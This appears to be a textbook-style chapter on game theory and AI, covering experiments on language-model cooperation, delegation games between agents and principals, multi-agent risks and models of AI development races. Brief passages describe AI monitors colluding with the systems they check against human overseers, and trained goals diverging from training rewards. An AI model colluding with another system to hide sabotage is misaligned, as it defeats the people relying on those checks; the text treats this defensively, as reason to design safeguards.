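If the model put a fixed weight λ above 0.4 on its opponent's points, it would cooperate with everyone in the last round. Over all rounds, it cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection. In early rounds, even an altruist can retaliate to deter later defections. Retaliation in the last round can't deter anyone, so if the model still retaliated then, its objective would have to depend on how its opponent had behaved. Affonso's last-round figures combine all opponents, so they don't show whether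 it did.

Yao and colleagues found that agents cooperated over several rounds, but this was largely due to their prompt. In the bidding game, the prompt explained that lower bids would benefit everyone, and advised the agents to signal with a low bid, match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one. The agents did so and approached the highest joint payoff. This shows that Gemini can carry out a cooperative plan, but not that it would come up with one. When another prompt told agents only to maximise their total over several rounds, they changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started.

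Two agents played a Cournot game, in which each chooses how much to produce. Both began at the equilibrium quantity of 5 and earned 25 each. One agent then cut back to 4, and the other followed. By the fifth round both were producing 3.75, the quantity that maximizes their combined payoff, and earning about 28 each.

Yao and colleagues estimated from these choices how much each agent valued the other's profit. The estimated weight rose from zero to equal concern for both profits (equivalent to λ = 1/2). But near the end of the game agents raised their output again, and in the last round one played an exact best response for its own profit, which an agent with equal concern for both profits would not have done. The estimated weight therefore describes a strategy for a repeated game and is weak evidence of what the agent ultimately wanted.

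### Contributions that help nobody

The collective-risk game is better for separating concern for others from a failure to best-respond. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players start with 40 units each. The game lasts ten rounds, and in every round each player adds nothing, 2 units or 4 units to a common pool. Players keep whatever they have left if the pool holds at least 120 units at the end. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

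Contributing nothing is an equilibrium whenever the risk p is below 1. When p is at least 1/2, there are also equilibria that reach the target exactly, such as everyone contributing 20. The group does better by contributing nothing when p is below 1/2 and by reaching the target when p is above 1/2. At p = 0.1, each player expects to keep 36 if everyone contributes nothing, but keeps 20 if everyone contributes 20. At p = 0.9, each player expects to keep only 4 if everyone contributes nothing.

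At p = 0, there is no catastrophe to prevent and any contribution is lost, so a selfish player and an altruist would both contribute nothing. Huynh and colleagues tested five models over 3,950 games, varying the risk, the wording and the partners. This table gives the average total that each player contributed when all six were copies of the same model. For the last three columns, they worded the prompt more plainly and told each player that only its own final cash mattered to it.

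| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the original prompt, four of the five models gave away about half their units or more for no return. When the prompt stated the goal, Claude and Gemini almost stopped doing this, so they could work out that contributing was pointless. Making the wording plainer without stating the goal made little difference.

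Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing an equal share at high risk, and it did so only when the goal was stated. Claude and Gemini contributed an equal share even at a risk of 10 per cent. Extreme risk aversion might explain that, but it can't explain contributions when there is no risk. When asked separately which plan paid more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly at every risk level tested, yet with the original prompt they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk.

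Each model also played with five scripted partners. If the partners always contribute 4, the pool reaches the target without the model's help, and if they never contribute, the pool can't reach it. In both cases the best response is to give nothing. A model that doesn't know its partners are scripted might reasonably contribute for a while to find out how they behave, but that reason no longer applies once the outcome is settled. After that point, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave about one unit or less per game, while Qwen3 and Grok gave between 8 and 16. Arithmetic errors may explain some of these contributions, since the prompt listed what each player gave but not the total.

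Qwen3 made the opposite mistake with partners who always contributed 2 units. It matched them for nine rounds and then gave nothing in the tenth, so the group nearly always missed its target by 2. Qwen3 had 22 units left before the final round. Contributing 2 would have secured the other 20, whereas keeping all 22 was worth 19.8 on average with a 10 per cent risk of losing them, and only 2.2 with a 90 per cent risk. Withholding the last contribution left both Qwen3 and its partners worse off on average at every risk tested, so neither self-interest nor generosity explains it. Defecting in the last round is standard advice for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and Qwen3 may have applied it to a game where it doesn't work.

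### Which mechanisms produced cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues also tested whether language models cooperate under mechanisms that make cooperation an equilibrium for selfish players. With repetition, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, partners change every round, but each player sees its partner's recent record. In a longer version, it also sees the records of that partner's past partners. With mediation, each model proposes a mediator, and with contracts, each proposes a set of payments. In both cases, the models vote and then play under the winning proposal.

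The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0 is the payoff if all players defect and 100 is the payoff if all cooperate. The first five columns cover every combination of the six models. The last column covers a simulated population after higher-earning models had gained users.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average | Average after selection |
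|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 36 | 33 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation | 41 | 4 | 17 | 67 | 32 | – |
| Reputation, longer records | 36 | 2 | 10 | 43 | 23 | – |
| Mediation | 83 | 67 | 47 | 81 | 69 | 100 |
| Contracts | 84 | 71 | 88 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

Contracts worked best overall, and by a wide margin in the public goods game. One good proposal was often enough, because the other models usually recognised it and voted for it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, most proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, so the models had little to work out.

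Mediation worked well for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash, which all averaged more than 85 on this scale. GPT-5.2 averaged 76, Qwen3-30B 58 and GPT-4o 24. The two weakest models often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the dominant choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

Reputation worked poorly, although in theory it can support cooperation as well as the other mechanisms can. A reputation should reward cooperation, but the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. Giving them more information about past partners made the results worse.

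The ranking was different in the stag hunt, where the only obstacle is a lack of trust. Reputation raised the average from 3.67 to about 4.9 points out of 5, while contracts raised it only to 4.33. Tewolde and colleagues think contracts may have been too complicated for the weaker models.

Another model classified the reasons the players gave for their choices. The most common were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. Concern for the group was rare, so these models seem to have cooperated because the mechanisms gave them a higher payoff for doing so.

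### When users choose the agents that earn most

Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection among the six models by treating users' choice of model as a game. Each user picks one model to play for them and receives the payoff it earns against the models other users picked. All six start with equal shares of users, and those that earn more gain users over 1,000 steps.

Without a mechanism to support cooperation, selection removed models that sometimes cooperated, such as GPT-4o, and payoffs fell almost to what they would be if every model defected. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured models that cooperated with each other, and payoffs rose almost to the maximum.

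A model's average payoff against a mixed population can be a poor guide to how well it will do once that population changes. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B initially averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 from universal defection. Claude had sometimes been too generous. But against the population that eventually emerged, Qwen3-30B earned 1.47, slightly less than the 1.50 earned by the most successful models. Universal defection is still an equilibrium under every mechanism, so a population that started with mostly defectors might not have moved to cooperation.

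Another way to study selection is to have models write complete strategies in advance. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, asked models from four Chinese laboratories for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A single outside model coded all the strategies, so that differences in coding skill would not affect the comparison. Each simulated population had twelve agents, four with each attitude, and successful attitudes spread until only one remained. By chance alone, the aggressive strategies would have taken over in a third of the 500 runs. With the standard prompt, they took over in 1 per cent of runs for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 in between.

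Aggression failed because the other strategies retaliated. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies never cooperated, and earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones. The four laboratories differed from each other by up to 8 percentage points, but the Chinese average was 5 per cent, the same as the average for Western models in earlier work. The data are weaker evidence on whether cooperative or neutral strategies do better, because the two kinds cooperated with each other nearly all the time and so earned much the same. Which of them won was largely due to chance.

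Retaliation is harder in a large anonymous group, where a player who stops cooperating hurts everybody. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write 9,216 strategies for three social dilemmas, half with a selfish attitude and half with a collective one. The strategies could respond only to the number of players who had cooperated. Then 512 simulated users copied the model and attitude of users who had earned more.

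In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total payoffs were low, partly because free-riding on a public good gives a larger advantage in a larger group. The researchers assigned the attitudes, so the result concerns the instructions users would come to give, not how the models would act without them.

Huynh and colleagues found that population size can matter as well as group size. In a single collective-risk game, the player who contributes less ends up with more, whether or not the group reaches its target. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the lowest contributor. At a risk of 90 per cent, groups drawn from the selected population reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when every model was equally likely to be drawn. In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, selection at medium and high risk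 instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which reliably contributed its share. In the larger population, a low contributor still earns more than the others in its group, but its group fails more often, and it also competes with players whose groups succeeded.

### Reading objectives from play

We can infer a player's payoffs from its choice only if we already know that it best-responds and what it expects the others to do. A model may cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma because its objective includes the other player's points. It may also be trying to encourage cooperation in later rounds, predicting that a similar model will make the same choice, repeating a pattern from its training, or misinterpreting the game. The next table compares four situations that rule out some of these explanations.

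| Situation | Wants only its own points | Gives enough weight to others' points | What some models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma | Defects | Cooperates | Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in just over half of last rounds across several dilemmas |
| Collective-risk game with no risk | Gives nothing | Gives nothing | Four of five models gave about half or more |
| Collective-risk game, outcome already settled | Gives nothing | Gives nothing | Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept giving |
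| Public goods game, others' average contribution stated | Gives nothing | Gives everything | The largest Qwen 2.5 gave about half a token more for each extra token |

The first and last situations can distinguish selfishness from concern for others only if the player best-responds, which the middle two test. If a model gives units away when doing so helps nobody, we can't use its generosity elsewhere to estimate how much it cares about others.

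In the last situation, Teo told models what the others would contribute on average and recorded their replies. Stating the average removes the need to guess what the model expects. A player who wants only its own tokens should give nothing, whatever the others do. A player who puts a fixed weight on the others' tokens should give either nothing or everything, because each token it contributes has the same effect. Teo describes the models' replies as best responses, but matching the others halfway, as many people also do, is not a best response for either kind of player. Either a wish for fairness or simple imitation would explain this matching.

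A model that fails to choose the response that maximizes its points may be successfully pursuing another goal. The original collective-risk prompt said that the group "must" reach its target. A model that treated reaching the target as its goal would contribute even at zero risk, and would stop when told that only its own cash mattered, as Claude and Gemini did. They still contributed under the plainer wording, but that version also described a target. Tewolde and colleagues avoided some of this ambiguity by stating the goal in every game, but they therefore learned less about what the models do without a stated goal.

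Another problem is that the famous games and their standard solutions appear throughout models' training text. Affonso replaced the names of the actions with neutral labels, as did Tewolde and colleagues, but payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are nearly as recognisable as the name of the game. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that familiarity is partly why the models they tested did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that defects in the last round may therefore be reasoning about the game or only reproducing a solution from its training text.

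Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect contributions more than changes in the incentives do. Huynh and colleagues found that, with the original prompt, four of their five models contributed almost the same amount whether the risk was above or below the level at which reaching the target becomes worthwhile. But one rewording that left the rules unchanged cut Grok's contribution from 35 units to 21, and deleting two hints about equal shares raised Qwen3's from 18 to 35. An estimate of either model's concern for others based on these contributions would have changed just as much.

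A stronger test is to change the payoffs and check whether play changes where the theory predicts it should. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round between 70 and 90 per cent and found no clear effect. With their payoffs, retaliation can sustain cooperation once that chance is above about a half, so the theory predicts no change over this range. Testing a chance of 30 per cent would have been more informative. With reputation, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 points as the chance rose over the same range, although a longer future should make a good record more valuable.

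## Modelling conflict and cooperation among AI systems

In most of these experiments, the language models played for their own points. Outside the laboratory, an AI agent usually acts for a person or an organisation, called its principal, and what matters is how well the principals do. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, model this with two payoff tables for the same actions. The agents make all the choices. One table lists their payoffs, and the other lists the principals' payoffs.

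### Two cars and their passengers

In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car values the autobahn at 6 and the beachfront at 2. If both cars choose the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The passengers' payoffs are different:

| Car 1, car 2 | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
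| Autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to take it, which gives the passengers 2 and 3. Both passengers would be happiest if car 1 took the beachfront and car 2 the autobahn, which would give them 4 and 6.

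Sourbut and colleagues separate problems of control, between an agent and its principal, from problems of cooperation among the agents. Either kind can come from what the agents want (alignment) or from how well they pursue it (capability), which gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

| | One agent | All the agents together |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment** | How similar the agent's preferences are to its principal's | How similar the agents' preferences are to each other |
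| **Capability** | How close the agent comes to a best response | How much better the agents do than in their worst equilibrium |

To measure individual alignment, we put the agent's and the principal's payoffs on the same scale. In the simplest version, both run from −1 to 1. We then find the outcome where the two payoffs differ most and subtract half of that difference from 1. Car 1's payoff differs most from its passenger's when car 1 alone takes the beachfront, where the car gets −1/3 and the passenger gets 1. The difference is 4/3, so car 1's alignment is 1/3. Car 2's alignment is 5/6.

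In their simulations, Sourbut and colleagues use a version based on the payoff correlation ρ between agent and principal, with all outcomes weighted equally:

individual alignment = 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2)

This gives 0.24 for car 1 and 0.90 for car 2. It has the advantage that an agent scores 0 only if its preferences are exactly opposite to its principal's.

An agent's individual capability is where its payoff falls between the worst and best it could get, given what the others do. Both cars score 1 in equilibrium.

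Collective alignment compares each agent's rescaled payoffs with the group's total, giving more weight to agents with larger payoffs. It is 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences. The two cars score 1/3 and their passengers score 5/8, so the passengers' preferences are more closely aligned than the cars'.

Collective capability is the share of the gap between the worst equilibrium total and the best possible total that the agents can be relied on to close by any means, such as talking or signing contracts. The cars' total is 6 in equilibrium and 8 at best, so a collective capability of 0.5 guarantees a total of at least 7.

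### Why obedient, capable agents are not enough

Perfect control does not guarantee a good outcome. Suppose each agent has exactly its principal's payoffs and always best-responds, and the two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0. Both defect, so each principal gets 0.01 instead of the 0.99 each would have received from mutual cooperation.

Agents with similar preferences can still produce poor outcomes for their principals. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in the Traveler's Dilemma, as the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1, but the principals' loss at the only equilibrium approaches the full difference between their best and worst possible payoffs.

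Small mistakes can also lead to large losses. Suppose two agents each choose A, B or C. Choosing A gives an agent 100 if the other also chooses A and 1 otherwise. Choosing B gives 0.95 if the other also chooses B and 0 otherwise, and choosing C always gives 0. A is always the best choice, so the only equilibrium gives both agents 100. But two agents with an individual capability of 0.95 could both choose B and get 0.95 each.

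Agents may fail to maximise their principals' total gains even if they are fully aligned with their principals and fully capable, both alone and together. If one agent counts its principal's gains in cents and the other in dollars, a plan that maximises the agents' total gives the first principal's gains a hundred times the weight of the second's. No principal could then do better without another doing worse, but the principals' total gains may be far below the maximum.

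Sourbut and colleagues combine these problems in a bound on the principals' average loss, which is the difference between the highest average payoff they could get and the one they do get:

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r(w₀ − w_ε) + r(1 − CC)(w* − w₀) + R

- The first term is the cost of agents wanting different things from their principals. IAᵢ is agent i's alignment, m̂ᵢ is the size of its principal's payoffs, n is the number of agents, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance.
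- The second term is the cost of individual mistakes. The agents' average payoff is w₀ in their worst equilibrium and w_ε in the worst outcome their individual capabilities allow. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals'.
- The third term is the cost of failing to cooperate. CC is collective capability, and w* is the highest average payoff the agents could reach.
- The remainder R reflects differences in scale, like cents and dollars. It can be made zero if every agent's payoffs have the same scale relative to its principal's, or if all the agents have the same preferences.

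The bound shows where losses can come from, but it can be too loose to be useful. When both cars take the autobahn, the bound is about 3.67 per passenger, of which 2.33 comes from misalignment. The actual loss is 2.5, and the passengers' average loss could not exceed 3.5 in any outcome, so the bound doesn't exclude any outcome.

A second bound is tighter in this example. It limits the gap measured by the Stavrianos score, between the players' best-case values and their highest possible social welfare. Each car's best-case value is 6, but the cars can average at most 4, so the gap is 2. The bound is also 2 here, and it shrinks to zero as collective alignment approaches 1.

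Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random games with about ten outcomes. They varied one measure at a time, kept the other three at 0.9, and generated 25 games at each step. The principals did better as any of the four measures rose, and alignment mattered more than capability, perhaps because coordinating is easy in such small games. The simulations covered only pure strategies, since no practical method finds every mixed approximate equilibrium. The trends were similar in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, but the bounds were looser. All of these games were random payoff tables, which may not resemble real situations.

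Capability is harder to estimate from observed play than alignment is. If agents always perform at the same level, an observer may never see the better and worse outcomes needed for comparison. The observer also needs to see the agents act alone and together.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies failures among AI agents by the agents' payoffs and by whether we want them to cooperate. Agents that share a goal can miscoordinate. Agents whose goals only partly agree can end up in conflict, which here means any outcome they could change to benefit one agent without hurting another. Mutual defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore a conflict, even if neither agent is hostile. Collusion is cooperation that we don't want, usually because it harms a third party.

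To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues simulated two AI drivers that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now an old model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while untrained copies failed in only 2. Each driver had learned a good rule, but the rules were incompatible. Letting the drivers talk first would probably have solved this, though an emergency may leave no time for it.

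GovSim, a 2024 test, models conflict among groups of language-model agents that share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gains by taking more, but the resource collapses if they all take too much. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. Those models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones, but the incentive to take too much has not changed.

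Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination. But conflict and collusion could get worse as agents improve, because more capable agents are better at pursuing objectives that differ from what we want.

Collusion can arise without anyone intending it. Pricing programs that use trial and error may learn to keep prices high because doing so is profitable for all of them. In a payoff table that lists only the sellers, this looks like successful cooperation. Similarly, some AI safety methods rely on one system checking another, and would fail if the two cooperated against the people overseeing them.

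Mixed motives can arise even when one organisation controls every agent. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that agents in different departments may each pursue a sensible objective and produce a poor result overall, and that agents that are safe individually are not guaranteed to be safe as a group.

### A race to build the first AI

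AI developers can also come into conflict. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

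A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, so this is a common-payoff game. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all the others choose safety s. A team considers lowering its own safety by a tiny amount ε:

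1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win replaces a rival's AI with its own, which is worth s − s(1 − e) = se. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ.
2. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en)

The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses full safety and there is no disaster.

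With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2 and has an expected payoff of 1/4. If both chose full safety, each would still win half the time, but its expected payoff would be 1/2. Either team could then gain by reducing its own safety level, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

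| Teams | Enmity | Know no capabilities | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always increases the risk. More teams usually increase it too, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

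In this model, risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If teams know everyone's capability, the leader can be careful only when it is well ahead. When the runner-up is close, the leader has to cut its own precautions until the runner-up no longer gains by cutting its precautions further. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, and sometimes it still wins.

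### How later models change the picture

The teams in this model choose once and cannot respond to each other. Many later models drop that assumption. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers choose between safe and unsafe work over many rounds. Unsafe work is faster and cheaper, but the risk falls only on those who do it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) studies the same race on networks of developers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) keeps the original race but has developers promise to share very large profits, so that those who lose the race are less badly off.

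The result about information changes most when rivals can react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build up a hidden lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong's teams can't react, so information only helps them see when cutting corners is to their advantage.

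In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that sharing the research itself would help even more. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. In practice, publication is slower and less complete, and foreign rivals could use the findings too.

Gan also separates two reasons for racing. Each laboratory wants to win the prize, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. In an illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. Removing the prize first closes over 90 per cent of the gap between the two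 probabilities. If we average over both orders of removing the two causes, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap.

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions from another group's scenario, so they are not evidence of how dangerous AI is. If racing instead carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the prize's average share falls to 44 per cent. The conclusion that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule also depends on how its rivals respond.

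### Whether the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a stag hunt

Whether developers can slow down together depends on what each would do if it expected the other to slow down. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 10. They get 5 each if both race or both hold back ("pace"), while a developer that races alone gets 8 and leaves 2 for the other. Each developer that races has a probability q of causing a disaster, independently of the other, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. A developer's expected payoffs are:

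| | q = 20% | q = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 5 | 5 |
| It races alone | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Only the other races | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Both race | 3.2 | 1.8 |

At 20 per cent, racing is better whatever the other developer does, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Above 37.5 per cent it becomes a stag hunt, in which each developer's best response is to do what the other does. At 40 per cent, for example, a developer should pace if it thinks the probability that the other will pace is above three quarters. Above 60 per cent, pacing is better whatever the other does.

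Fudenberg and Koh find the same three ranges in their richer model. Of the two patterns, racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium at low risk, both are at intermediate risk, and only pacing is at high risk.

Developers that can verify each other's restraint have reason to keep to it in a stag hunt, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma verification isn't enough without penalties or a binding rule. The developers may disagree about which game they are in. If one believes q is 40 per cent and knows that its rival believes it is 20 per cent, it expects the rival to race, so it races too.

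Making racing safer can also make a disaster more likely. If two developers are pacing when q is 40 per cent and a safety advance lowers q to 20 per cent, both prefer to race, and the chance of a disaster rises from 0 to 36 per cent. If they were already racing, the same advance would cut that chance from 64 to 36 per cent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher risk likewise makes pacing easier to sustain, but so does faster progress in safety research, which lets firms pace at a higher speed.

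Developers' 2026 calls for a coordinated slowdown fit both descriptions. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to control the pace of development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown might be necessary but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. A RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the same label in its title.

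In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and the heads of several rival companies expressed support. If they meant that each would slow down if the others did, they were describing a stag hunt. But such statements are weak evidence that the companies are in one, because a developer in a Prisoner's Dilemma also wants its rivals to slow down and would say the same.

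Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan argues that it won't slow the race, since each company still gains as much from going faster, though the audits might lower the risk in other ways. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed principles for legislation. Legislation would suit a Prisoner's Dilemma because a law can bind everyone.

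Critics question the motives and methods. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei asked for a slowdown. Others warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators with bank regulators, arguing that banks listen to regulators because they can impose serious penalties.

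Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". An agreement among rivals to slow down may prevent a disaster, but it may also be the kind of collusion that competition law exists to stop. We can't tell which it is from a payoff table containing only the developers, because it leaves out customers and everyone else at risk. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that by December Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

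*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind another country. The two-developer example shows how this could happen without anyone miscalculating, since a developer gains by racing alone at any risk below 37.5 per cent.

### What each assumption recommends

In the Prisoner's Dilemma version of the race, it makes no difference to the developer's choice whether it assumes the worst case, the best case or equilibrium. It races in all three cases. Under the best-case assumption, it does so in the hope that its rival will pace and leave it with 6.4. The assumptions recommend different actions only in the stag hunt, where q is 40 per cent:

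| Assumption about the rival | Recommended action | Expected payoff | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Race | 1.8 | If the rival paces, the developer gets 4.8 instead of 5 |
| Best case | Pace | 5 | If the rival races, the developer gets 1.2 instead of 1.8 |
| Equilibrium | Pace or race, depending on which equilibrium it expects | 5 or 1.8 | Either of the above |

The developer loses 0.6 if it wrongly trusts the rival and 0.2 if it wrongly distrusts it, so the developer needs to be more than 75 per cent confident in the rival before it paces.

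The developer's mistakes affect others differently from how they affect the developer itself. If it races because it wrongly expects its rival to race, the rival's payoff falls from 5 to 1.2, and the chance of a disaster rises from 0 to 40 per cent. If it paces because it wrongly expects its rival to pace, its restraint still lowers that chance from 64 to 40 per cent. A member of the public who cared only about avoiding disaster would therefore want the developer to pace regardless of what the rival did.

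Other decisions about AI call for different assumptions because their errors have different consequences. Suppose a company uses one AI system to check another's work for sabotage. If the company makes the best-case assumption that the two won't collude and is wrong, sabotage may go unnoticed. Wrongly assuming that they will collude leads only to unnecessary checks. Designers of such safeguards therefore have good reason to plan for collusion.

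When one company gives several agents the same goal, worst-case planning can be wasteful because the agents have no reason to hurt each other. The main danger is that they will follow incompatible conventions, like the two emergency drivers. Agents that bargain for different customers have goals that only partly agree, so equilibrium is a more natural starting point for them. But its prediction can be no more accurate than the payoffs in the table.

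### Rewards, goals and behaviour

The rewards a developer used to train an AI system may be the wrong payoffs to use when modelling it because, as Turner later warned on the essay with Stavrianos, they need not be the trained system's goal. For example, a car trained with rewards for passenger comfort might have learned to prefer wide roads. A payoff table based on the training reward would then show the car as perfectly aligned with a passenger who wants comfort, and would wrongly predict that the car would choose a smooth narrow road over a bumpy wide one.

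One reply is that equilibrium models don't need a theory of the system's inner workings. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, payoffs can describe any sufficiently consistent pattern of choices, whatever produced it. Sourbut and colleagues take this view of their agents, using "utility" to mean the preferences embodied in an agent's behaviour, without implying anything about its wellbeing. We would then estimate the car's payoffs from the roads it chooses and treat the rewards used in training as at most a clue.

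This reply answers the objection to the models themselves, but not the objection to specifying them carelessly. The reply also holds only if a system's behaviour is consistent, but some language models change their choices when only the wording of a game changes. Payoffs that fit a system's past choices may not predict its choices in a new situation.

Even consistent behaviour can have more than one explanation. Suppose car 1 always takes the autobahn while car 2 is there. It may have the payoffs in the cars' table, so that it is best-responding but poorly aligned with its passenger. Or it may have exactly its passenger's payoffs but a faulty map, so that its alignment is 1 and its capability is 0. Correcting the map would fix the problem only in the second case. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to see what the car does when conditions change, for instance when roadworks make the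 autobahn slower than the beachfront.
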